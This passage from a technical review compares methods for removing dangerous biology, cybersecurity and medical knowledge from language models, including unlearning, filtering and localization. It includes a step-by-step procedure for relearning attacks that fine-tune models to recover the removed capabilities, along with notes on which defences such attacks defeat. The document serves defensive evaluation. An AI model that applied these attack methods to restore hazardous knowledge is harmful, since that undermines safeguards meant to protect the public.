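Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average vector and the top components before it calculates the unlearning loss, which directs the changes toward the minor components. The experiments combine it with MLP breaking, a relative of circuit breaking that acts on the output of each MLP. The attacker fine-tunes on 80 percent of the forget set, and the test covers the other 20 percent. The two parts share little information, so any recovery should come mostly from hidden knowledge rather than from the attacker's examples.

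| Method | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The combination gave the best result among the low-compute methods and lowered MMLU by less than a point. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU alone lowered the scores after the attack by only 3.8 and 1.3 points, and adding it to CIR lowered them by a further 5.6 and 3.3. Removing random or middle-ranking components instead of the top ones gave almost no benefit over CIR alone, which supports the researchers' explanation. They did not compare the method with a model trained on filtered data, so it is unclear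 how close it comes to never having learned the capability.

### Blocking spurious suppressors

A different explanation is that unlearning leaves the parameters that produce a dangerous answer in place and recruits others to oppose them. Fine-tuning then only has to disturb these "spurious suppressors" for the answer to return. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, try to prevent this with a method they call FDCU. It scores each parameter's contribution to the dangerous answer *y*:

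Aᵢ = θᵢ · ∂log *p*(*y*) / ∂θᵢ

A positive score means the parameter promotes the answer. For parameters that score zero or below, FDCU shrinks updates to about a twentieth of their normal size, so unlearning acts mainly on the parameters that promote the answer. A second mask protects parameters that matter for general performance.

The clearest support for the suppressor explanation comes from a refusal test on Qwen2.5-3B. The model at first refused about 91 percent of harmful requests both with and without the suppressor mask. After retraining, it refused 88.6 percent with the mask and 81.2 percent without it. On WMDP, FDCU used CIR's unlearning loss and improved on CIR by less than one percentage point after retraining, and in one of six comparisons CIR did slightly better. The attack was also light, training small adapters for three passes on a fifth of the forget set. The suppressor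 explanation may be right, but these results give a developer little reason to prefer FDCU to CIR.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, starts much earlier, combining data filtering with unlearning steps throughout pretraining. It uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

A classifier ranks educational web pages by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked pages until they make up 20 percent of all tokens. In a test sample, this cut caught 99 percent of the medical documents, although more than half of what it removed was not medical. The most medical of the removed pages, equal to 5 percent of the original tokens, become the forget set. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on these pages:

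θ ← θ + *c*η∇L(forget)

The multiplier *c* is 5 in the three smaller models and 3 in the largest. Plain gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but in DETER the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps repair the damage, so no retain term is needed. Gradient ascent did better than six gentler objectives, including MaxEnt, in a 113-million-parameter model.

The two kinds of step also need separate optimizer records, the running averages of past gradients that set the size and direction of each update. When they shared these records in the smallest model, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. DETER increases pretraining compute by about 2 percent and training memory by a third to a half.

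Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each one on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it took to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The attacker used the fastest learning rate found for each model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens:

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
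|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

Before the attack, the losses of the largest models differed from the unfiltered model's as follows:

| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
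|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

DETER therefore made medicine harder to relearn than the other methods did, and harmed biology less than token filtering or RMU. Timing seems to be essential, because when the researchers instead applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, the attacker needed only about 5 percent more tokens than with filtering alone.

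But all of these attacks need very little training. Undoing DETER in the largest model took about 51 steps and 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010 percent of the model's pretraining data. Undoing filtering alone took about three steps. DETER increases the training needed about twentyfold, but the amount is still very small.

A model can also match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed without regaining medical knowledge, because it can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers. When the 521-million-parameter filtered model reached that target, its loss on medical questions was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before the attack. The DETER model's was 2.32 above at the same target. For the two largest models, the researchers continued the attack to 0.08 percent of pretraining, or 16 million tokens at the largest size. By the end, DETER still did better than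 document filtering on medical questions, but token filtering had caught up with it. The twentyfold figure therefore overstates DETER's advantage in protecting knowledge.

The growth with model size is promising, but it is based on one pretraining run per size and a single subject. Glarou and Jaggi do not know why suppression during pretraining lasts longer. They suggest combining it with token filtering but have not tested the combination.

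### Closing the gap with localization

Localization's main advantage is that the developer can delete part of the model, and most of these methods lack it. Unlearning can make up for this by replacing enough of the old weights. UNDO did this in small models and was as robust as perfect filtering, but it took nearly as much compute as another training run. TAR, SAM, CIR, MCU and FDCU need much less compute, but none has been shown to match a filtered or localized model under a strong attack.

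UNDO makes most sense when a danger is discovered after training, or when a company already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one and only has to add an unlearning step first. It is a poor way to serve many groups of users, because each capability profile needs its own distillation. With four subjects, the fifteen restricted profiles would take as many training steps as nine to twelve retraining runs, while GRAM needs only one run.

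DETER can be more robust than document filtering, which GRAM only matched under a limited attack. This makes it a serious alternative to localization for open-weight models that nobody needs for the dangerous subject. It takes little extra compute, but the developer has to choose and label the subject before training, and no version of the model keeps the capability for trusted users. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare DETER with SGTM, and nobody has attacked DETER and a localized model under the same conditions.

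## Testing whether the capability can be trained back

The result of a relearning attack depends on the training text, the learning rate and the score the attacker is trying to reach, so a figure such as "350 steps" means little without those details. Differences in these choices also explain why published estimates of how long filtering withstands an attack range from a hundred thousand to more than 300 million tokens.

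### The steps of a relearning test

Someone who wants to test a model can proceed as follows.

1. Decide whom the attack represents, and start from the model that person would have. A customer of a fine-tuning service cannot choose which modules are on, whereas someone who holds the weights can change anything in them.
2. Choose the training text and a separate test. Text on the removed subject represents a deliberate attack. Unrelated text represents an ordinary user who may bring the capability back by accident.
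3. Set a budget in tokens as well as steps, and record the score along the way. One step may cover forty thousand tokens in one experiment and half a million in another.
4. Repeat the attack at several learning rates. A low rate may barely change the model within the budget, a high one may ruin it, and the best rate can differ between two models.
5. Fix the stopping threshold in advance. This is usually the loss or accuracy of a model that trained normally on all the data.
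6. Run the same attacks on an oracle or a filtered model, and report the strongest recovery for each model instead of the average.

In the localization and suppression experiments compared below, only Glarou and Jaggi report searching for the learning rate and schedule that restore the capability fastest in each model. They cite a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues, who found that stronger fine-tuning settings can greatly reduce the durability reported in earlier tests.

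A high loss before the attack is a poor substitute for this procedure. Glarou and Jaggi compared two variants of DETER in models with 224 million parameters. One raised the loss on PubMed papers by 25.2 and the other by 8.1, but the variant with the larger increase took less fine-tuning to undo.

### Uncovering old knowledge and teaching new knowledge

Fine-tuning on a removed subject can raise a model's score by uncovering knowledge that was still in the weights, which means that the removal failed. It can also raise the score by teaching the subject from scratch, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the removal failed.

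Deeb and Roger separated the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They divided facts into groups that reveal nothing about each other, fine-tuned the model on some of the groups, and tested it on the others. Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn the birthplaces of 200 people. Relearning the first hundred gives no information about the second hundred, so a model that had lost all 200 would still have to guess those. If the model does better than guessing, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

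This attack recovered 88 percent of models' pre-unlearning accuracy on facts they had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust when models had learned the facts in an additional fine-tuning phase. Tests that first teach a model invented facts may therefore overstate how robust an unlearning method is.

Most tests of localized models are less strict, because they split their data by document rather than by independent fact. Two biology articles share vocabulary and background knowledge, so training on one lowers the loss on the other even in a model that never learned any biology. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the treated model with an oracle or a filtered model under the same attack. If both recover equally fast, there is no sign of hidden knowledge.

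Fine-tuning on unrelated text shows more clearly whether a model still holds the knowledge. Text without biology cannot teach the model any, so a higher biology score afterward must come from something the weights already held. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Doshi and Stickland, who found that such training restores unlearned knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery in their filtered models. This kind of recovery also matters in practice, because people routinely fine-tune open-weight models for other purposes.

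### SGTM against filtering and RMU

Shilov and colleagues attacked the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models from which they had removed biology. They updated all the parameters on a mixture of half biology and half other articles, with 260,000 biology tokens in each step. They counted the steps until the model predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
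|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology text (3.7 percent of 3.7 billion). The attacker needed about two thirds of that amount to restore the SGTM model, but only a tenth of it to restore the RMU model. This is good evidence that RMU left most of the knowledge in the weights and that SGTM did not.

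The differences between SGTM and the two filters are too small to rank them. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so 325 and 350 may be consecutive measurements. Shilov and colleagues report only one attack setting per model, with no search over learning rates. A better attack might erase a gap of 25 steps, though probably not a sevenfold gap.

The SGTM model had a higher biology loss than the strictly filtered model for the first 150 steps of the attack. But it was also somewhat worse at general knowledge, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was about as high as SGTM's. They used step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one.

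From these starting points, the weakly filtered model took about as long to recover as the SGTM model, and SGTM's lead over the strict filter lasted only about 100 steps. Some of SGTM's original lead therefore came from its model being weaker in general. The control slightly favors the filters, because the saved versions of both filtered models had a slightly higher general loss than the SGTM model.

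The control also showed that SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. SGTM had the highest biology loss of the three methods before the attack, but the attack did not take longer as a result, which suggests that SGTM matched filtering.

### GRAM and adapters against MaxEnt

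Roland and colleagues limited the attacker's data instead of setting a threshold. The attacker gets 512 sequences, which for the 800-million-parameter model is about 1.3 percent of the training text on each subject. The attacker can make up to 200 passes through them, or about 105 million tokens, at a quarter of the highest learning rate used in pretraining. Training stops early when the loss on separate text no longer improves, and the lowest loss counts as the result. This represents someone with little text but plenty of computing power.

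Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt in these models, while GRAM and the LoRA adapters stayed close to data filtering. The smaller experiment on children's stories shows the same pattern. There the attacker trained for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios on the removed topics, where lower means better removal:

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | Increase |
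|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

After the attack, the MaxEnt model was almost as good at the removed topics as a model trained on them normally. The results for GRAM and filtering were too close to tell apart. The adapters had the lowest final ratio, but this again partly reflects their weaker base model.

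GRAM's resistance depends heavily on the auxiliary spread, the share of dangerous-subject batches that also update the shared weights. The ratio after the attack rose from 0.78 with a spread of 0 to 0.97 with a spread of 1, where fine-tuning brings back almost all of the capability even though the developer has deleted a module. A developer therefore can't rely on having a removable module alone and has to test the spread they actually use.

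Larger models seemed to resist the attack better, but the attack was also much weaker relative to their training data. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the compute ratio after the attack moved closer to the ratio before it, for both GRAM and filtering. The attack used half a million tokens at every size, which is about 22 percent of the text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their adversary as limited. The trend is therefore poor evidence that a determined attacker would find a large GRAM model harder to restore.

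### NULLs against NPO

Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned their one-billion-parameter models on part of the Harry Potter text and measured the loss on another part. A standard transformer that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within 10 steps. The NULLs model with its Harry Potter sinks turned off improved at almost the same rate as a model that had never trained on the books.

The two parts of the text share characters and places, so any model will improve on the second part after training on the first. Comparing against the retrained model corrects for this, which makes the result more convincing than a slow recovery alone.

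During the attack, the sinks were switched off but still in the model, as they would be for a customer of a fine-tuning service whose provider controls the sinks. A test for an open-weight release would have to set the sinks to zero before the attack. The paper does not report that test, but the result should be similar because switched-off neurons contribute nothing to the output and receive no gradient.

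### REX after ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 500 steps on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, after removing the life-science material. The same training raised the original Qwen3.5 only from 83.2 to 84.0 percent on WMDP biology, so it taught the model almost no new biology. Any large increase in a treated model's score must therefore come mostly from knowledge the model already had.

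They compared REX with a control model that received only the RMU cleanup, with nothing copied or deleted. They also fine-tuned REX in two ways, with the copied experts attached or already deleted. The table gives WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent:

| Model | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
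| Original | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| RMU cleanup only | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 | 43.5 | 44.7 | 37.6 |
| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| REX, copies deleted after fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 34.0 |

The published headline result for Qwen3.5 biology, 42.8 percent, applies when a developer fine-tunes the full model in-house and deletes the copies just before release. Someone who downloads the released weights has no copies to attach, so the relevant figure for them is 63.0 percent. That figure applies directly if the developer releases the cleaned base model. If the developer releases the fine-tuned version, the downloader starts from a score of 42.8 percent.

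Jin and colleagues do not report what happens when someone fine-tunes that released version again. Its score would probably rise. While the copies are attached, the model already answers 80.8 percent of the biology questions correctly, so repairing the experts that RMU damaged would do little to reduce the training loss. Deleting the copies exposes the damage again, and further fine-tuning can then start to repair it.

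The researchers measure durability by the share of the original reduction that survives fine-tuning:

share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

For Qwen3.5 biology, REX keeps 80 percent of its reduction if the copies stay attached during fine-tuning ((83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) ≈ 0.80) and 40 percent if the developer deletes them before fine-tuning. The model that received only the RMU cleanup keeps 11 percent.

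Deletion therefore does help a developer who releases weights. With the copies deleted first, the model scored 15.8 points lower than the cleanup-only control after fine-tuning, compared with 9.2 points lower before it. Qwen3.5's score of 63.0 percent after fine-tuning is also almost identical to its 62.9 percent after deletion but before cleanup, and the same two scores for Intern-S2 are 64.6 and 64.3 percent. The simplest explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning reversed the cleanup and left the effect of the earlier steps in place. The exceptions were Gemma 4 in biology and all three models in cybersecurity, where scores stayed well below their levels from before cleanup.

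REX's advantage over other methods also shrinks when the comparison uses the downloader's figure. Jin and colleagues report that, among methods that had not ruined the model, REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all six settings. With the copies deleted first, it is lowest in five. The exception is Gemma 4 cybersecurity, where PDU (the method that flattens the model's predictions) scores slightly lower, at 35.5 percent.

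Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the effect of several other methods. Gradient difference had lowered Gemma 4's biology score to 28.6 percent, below the score with REX, and fine-tuning raised it to 77.4 percent. Qwen3.5's biology score with PDU rose from 47.8 to 81.8 percent. Its score with NPO hardly changed, but only because NPO had removed so little of the capability.

All these results come from a single run with a low learning rate and no text on the removed subject. A deliberate attacker would not keep to those limits, so 63.0 percent is better read as the minimum a downloader could recover than as a worst case.

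### Why token budgets differ between studies

Filtering looks very durable in one study and very fragile in another:

| Study | Model size | Attack text | Measure of recovery | Result for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Papers on dangerous biology | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Little recovery after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology | Recovery after 85 to 92 million tokens |
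| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | PubMed papers | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers | Recovery after 0.10 million tokens |

The choice of text probably explains much of the difference between the last two. Shilov and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on Wikipedia's biology articles and tested it on more articles of the same kind, so the attacker had to catch up with a model already trained on that type of text. Glarou and Jaggi trained their unfiltered model on educational web pages but tested it on PubMed papers. The attacker trained the attacked model directly on PubMed papers, so it could match the unfiltered model by learning how such papers are written.

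The threshold matters because relearning is fast at first and then slows down. Suppose the loss after *n* million tokens of fine-tuning is

L(n) = 2.5 + 1/√(1 + n)

The model starts at a loss of 3.5 and reaches 3.0 after 3 million tokens of retraining, 2.7 after 24 million and 2.6 after 99 million. Lowering the target loss from 3.0 to 2.6 therefore makes the same model look 33 times as resistant to retraining. Using a better-trained reference model lowers the target like this.

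Loss and accuracy also measure different things. Loss falls as soon as a model picks up a subject's vocabulary, whereas accuracy on a hard multiple-choice question rises only when the model learns enough to prefer the right answer. This helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues saw so little recovery after training on three times as many tokens as Shilov and colleagues needed for full recovery.

The attacks also used different step sizes, with 260,000 biology tokens per step in the Wikipedia attack and about 41,000 PubMed tokens per step in the attack on the largest DETER model. If a model needs a certain number of updates to recover, larger steps use more tokens for the same progress. But the difference in step size accounts for a factor of only about six, while the token budgets for filtering differ by a factor of about 900. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the fastest learning rate, which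 lowers their figures by an unknown amount.

Model size does not explain the pattern. In the DETER experiments, restoring a filtered model took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion, so larger models were slightly easier to restore. If that held across studies, the 6.9-billion-parameter model should have been the easiest to restore, but it was the most resistant. The attack text and the measure of recovery must matter more than size.

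How to interpret an RMU result depends on whether the model was already trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to an unfiltered model, which regained the capability about seven times as fast as the filtered models did. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model trained on filtered data, and restoring the capability took about 1.5 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. The two results are compatible because RMU can add a little resistance to a filtered model and still be a poor replacement for filtering.

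Comparing methods within a study is therefore safer than comparing token counts between studies. Even then, the ranking holds only for the chosen measure. In the largest models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, undoing DETER took about nine times as many tokens as undoing token filtering, as measured by text prediction. But on medical questions, token filtering caught up when the attack continued.

### Strong attacks that are missing

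Within each study, localization during pretraining held up about as well as filtering, and post hoc unlearning was much easier to reverse. This pattern is convincing because it appears with three localization methods (SGTM, GRAM and NULLs) and three unlearning methods (RMU, MaxEnt and NPO). REX falls in between, as expected of a method that starts after the model has learned the subject. But no experiment here shows that a localized model resists relearning better than a well-filtered one, and filtering can also fail quickly.

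The most important missing test is a relearning attack on models trained with incomplete labels, where localization is supposed to have its main advantage. Roland and colleagues give no relearning result for the models they trained with half the labels missing. Shilov and colleagues attacked the Wikipedia model, whose labels contained an unknown number of errors, but report no attack on the bilingual models in which they controlled the share of missing labels. For both the half-labelled and the bilingual models, the evidence for absorption is a higher loss after ablation. An attack would show how much of the unlabelled material had gone into the deleted part.

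The papers on SGTM, GRAM and NULLs also don't test an attack as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used hundreds of millions of tokens on the removed subject against a model of several billion parameters. The largest GRAM model was attacked with only half a million distinct tokens per subject. None of the three papers reports fine-tuning on unrelated text alone, or a test with independent facts like the one Deeb and Roger designed.

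They also do not combine fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, a combination that defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering is to dangerous information in the prompt. The tests of REX leave out more basic attacks, namely fine-tuning the released model itself and fine-tuning on text about the subject it is supposed to lack.

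## What counts as evidence of removal

A model may do badly on a dangerous subject because it never learned the subject, because it can no longer use what it learned, because the removal damaged its abilities in general, or because the test is poor. Judging a claim of removal requires knowing which of these explanations the evidence rules out. Benchmark scores rule out less than loss measurements, controlled deletions, comparisons with an oracle model or attacks do. Only a documented training history is direct evidence that the model never learned the subject.

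### Low benchmark scores

A low score shows that the model does not readily answer the questions, but even it is hard to interpret because models can guess many multiple-choice answers. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the four answer options for each WMDP biology question without the question itself, and the models picked the right one 50 to 55 percent of the time. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. One of the models has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it probably had not memorized the answers.

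The researchers made two harder versions of the test. The first leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got right from the answer options alone, almost a third of the total, and keeps the other 868. The two filtered models answered 49 and 57 percent of the discarded questions correctly, but only about 34 percent of the rest. Some of the discarded questions may have been good ones, though. In one, only the right option is a true statement about how influenza viruses copy their RNA, so a model that knows virology could choose it without reading the question.

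The second version is a fill-in-the-blank (cloze) test, which hides the options. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer on its own, averaged over the answer's *n* tokens so that short answers have no advantage:

score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token)

Each answer's score is its total divided by its number of tokens, so a ten-token answer with a total of −15 scores −1.5 and beats a three-token answer with a total of −6, which scores −2. This format does not work for questions with options such as "Both A and C", and excluding them leaves 1,076 questions. With that many questions, guessing would score between about 22 and 28 percent in 95 out of 100 attempts. The filtered models scored 24.4 and 26.8 percent, within that range, so this version provides the best evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

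A filter might also lower scores by removing exam-like text, which would leave the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that had passed the blocklist. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained.

The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze version of the standard test but about 40 percent on the full multiple-choice version. An unlearned model that scores 27 percent on the full version is therefore doing worse than a model that knows little about the subject. This suggests that unlearning has disrupted how the model handles such questions, and the model may still have the knowledge.

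*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, now ranks the options differently, or can no longer write coherent text. The benchmark therefore also has models answer in their own words, and another model judges whether the answers contain the correct information.

Neighbouring subjects need testing too. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP with harmless questions close in meaning to the removed material, and with deliberate attempts to extract that material. Results from Jin and colleagues show why both additions are useful. After the RMU cleanup alone, Intern-S2 scored 33.3 percent on WMDP biology and 85.8 percent on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the WMDP score to 81.0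 percent, so most of the knowledge had still been there, although the earlier scores suggested very precise removal. The version with the copied experts deleted scored only 68.2 percent on the neighbouring subjects, but fine-tuning undid less of its removal.

### Higher loss

Loss avoids the problem of guessable options, but deleting part of a network can inflate it. In the bilingual experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the parameters that remain after ablation were trained mostly on English text, where Spanish words almost never appear. The ablated model may therefore give every Spanish word a lower probability than it would have if all 50,257 tokens were equally likely. Equal probabilities give a loss of log 50,257, or about 10.8. An average loss above that is a warning sign, since a model with no knowledge could do better by guessing evenly. In the DETER experiments, for example, the variant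 with the higher loss was easier to undo.

Shilov and colleagues correct for this with logit calibration. They add one adjustable number to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary, and train only these numbers to minimize

L = L(forget) + 100 · L(retain)

Suppose the vocabulary has one English word and one Spanish word, and the ablated model gives the Spanish word a probability of six in a million whatever the text. Its loss on Spanish is 12. Suppose calibration raises that probability to the *s* that minimizes −log *s* − 100 log(1 − *s*), the Spanish loss plus 100 times the English loss. The minimum is at *s* = 1/101, so the loss on Spanish falls to log 101, or about 4.6, while the loss on English rises by only 0.01.

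The added numbers are the same in every context, so they can correct the model's estimate of how common each word is but not its prediction of which Spanish word fits a particular sentence. Shilov and colleagues calibrated the filtered models in the same way to keep the comparison fair. Even after calibration, the model may be suppressing its knowledge of Spanish rather than lacking it, because calibration cannot repair a network that has kept what it learned but processes Spanish sentences badly.

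An average can also hide an uneven result. Ten tokens have an average loss of 4 if each has a loss of 4, or if nine have a loss of 2 and one has a loss of 22. In the second case, the model still predicts most of the text well. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the loss of every token in their biology test set. After ablation and calibration, SGTM had moved many tokens to moderately higher losses, with no sign that a few extreme values accounted for the average.

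A rise in loss concentrated on specialist terms does not rule out suppression. Deleting a GRAM module has mainly this effect, but when Roland and colleagues mapped the loss word by word in a few technical sentences, the pattern looked similar with MaxEnt, whose unlearning is much easier to reverse. Such a map shows which predictions have changed but not what remains in the weights.

Roland and colleagues note that loss is a strong predictor of performance on other tasks but may not give a complete picture. It could be a misleading measure of dangerous ability for laboratory protocols, where most words are ordinary. If only ten of a protocol's 500 tokens are critical details, a model could become twenty times worse at predicting those ten and its average loss would rise by just 0.06. Loss can also rise because a model has lost the style of scientific papers, even if it has kept the critical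 details.

WMDP measures dangerous capability more directly than loss does because it contains questions about specific facts, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a real biological threat may also require skills such as using tools and interpreting images. A claim based on loss therefore relies on an indirect measure of knowledge, which may be only part of the ability that matters.

### Controlled deletions

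Localization lets researchers test whether a particular part of the model causes a capability. The simplest control is to delete something else of the same size. Jin and colleagues did this with Intern-S2, before the RMU cleanup. The model scored 79.4 percent on WMDP biology. When they deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer and kept the copies, its score averaged 78.9 percent over five random selections. Deleting the eight copies per layer lowered the score to 64.3 percent. MMLU was about 82 percent in both cases.

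The control shows that the loss of biology capability did not come just from deleting that many parameters, but it is a weak test. The copies receive between 65 and 76 percent of the routing weight on biology text in the three models tested. If the 256 original experts share the rest about equally, eight of them together receive only about 1 percent, so deleting them could hardly have affected biology. A fairer control would copy the experts used most on a harmless subject, such as law, train the copies in the same way and then delete them. This should reduce capability in law but not in biology. GRAM already includes this kind of control, because its modules for different subjects are the same size and each one restores capability in its own subject.

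GRAM modules can also be tested at partial strength. As Roland and colleagues raised the strength *t* of one module from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on its subject rose steadily to about 1, while the ratio on general text stayed flat. If the module were only repairing general damage, general text should have improved too. The steady rise is more convincing than a comparison of fully on and fully off, especially because the model was trained only with modules at those two settings.

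However, a part can restore a capability without storing all of it, as the copied experts in REX probably did after cleanup. The deletion and activation tests show that the model needs the part to perform well, but not how much knowledge the other parameters hold.

### Comparison with an oracle

Comparing the treated model with an oracle addresses that question more directly, if both undergo the same attack. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show why this comparison is necessary in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. They studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class of object, and tried to restore the class using only the released model and the class name.

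One test for removal feeds random vectors into the last layer of a classifier that has unlearned a class. Vectors that the layer confidently assigns to a remaining class keep that label, and those it is least sure about get the label of the forgotten class. The test then retrains only the last layer on these vectors and checks the classifier on real images. Several unlearned classifiers recognized the forgotten class again. But a classifier retrained from scratch without the class can also learn to recognize it to some extent this way, because features learned from other objects are useful for new ones. Only some of the unlearning methods left a model that recovered more than this retrained classifier did. Without that comparison, an auditor would have concluded that the other methods had also left something behind.

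### Which checks work for post hoc unlearning

Post hoc unlearning usually leaves no separate part to delete, but a developer could run similar controls. To replace the random deletion, the developer could apply the same method at the same strength to a harmless subject, and check that the dangerous capability survives. To replace the gradual activation, the developer could mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

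θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*) θ(unlearned) + *t* θ(original)

These two controls can show that the weight changes caused the low score and that the effect is specific to the subject. But an update that only blocks access to the knowledge would pass both. The comparison with an oracle works for any method. For unlearning, it is the most informative of the three because it can expose knowledge the update left in place.

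### Failed attacks and training history

Elicitation tests try to draw out a capability that the model does not show by itself. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, searched automatically for text that would produce correct answers, disturbed the model's internal activity, and fine-tuned its weights. If an attack that teaches nothing about the subject brings out the capability, the model already had it. Even when every attack fails, a better one might succeed, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that their results give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

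Even a successful attack may not show that a model still has the dangerous knowledge. Disturbing the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores considerably but did not work on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than hidden biology knowledge.

Training history is a different kind of evidence because it does not depend on an attacker's skill. Suppose an attack finds hidden knowledge in 80 percent of the models that have it. An auditor who thinks an unlearned model is 90 percent likely to have hidden knowledge, because it once had the capability, should still think so with a probability of 64 percent after the attack fails:

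(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.64

For a model trained on carefully filtered data, the auditor might start with a probability of 5 percent. The same failed attack then lowers it to about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but identical test results can justify different conclusions when the starting probabilities differ.

By this standard, a filtered model has the best history, along with a filtered model whose adapters the developer has deleted. How good either history is depends on how much the filter missed. SGTM comes next, because labelled forget text never changes the parameters that stay, although unlabelled text can. GRAM's history is weaker because some of the labelled text also updates the shared weights. An unlearned model has the worst history because the developer knows that it learned the subject.

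This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who think that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, and they present filtering as a step towards such arguments. In the company decisions they mention, the developers instead assumed that the capability might be present. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Moonshot AI removed security material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it claimed only that the model scored lower, not that it lacked the capability.

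### What an outsider can verify

An auditor who has only the released weights can run benchmarks, measure loss and attack the model, but cannot tell from the weights how the developer produced them. A public REX model has the same number of experts as the original, so its structure does not show that any were deleted. Dehghani and colleagues' method works from weights alone, but the auditor still needs a retrained reference to interpret the result, and nobody has shown that the method works for language models.

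Training records allow stronger checks. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes logs that contain the parameters *w*, the data *d* and the update rule *g* at each step. The auditor repeats the calculation

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *g*ₜ(*w*ₜ, *d*ₜ)

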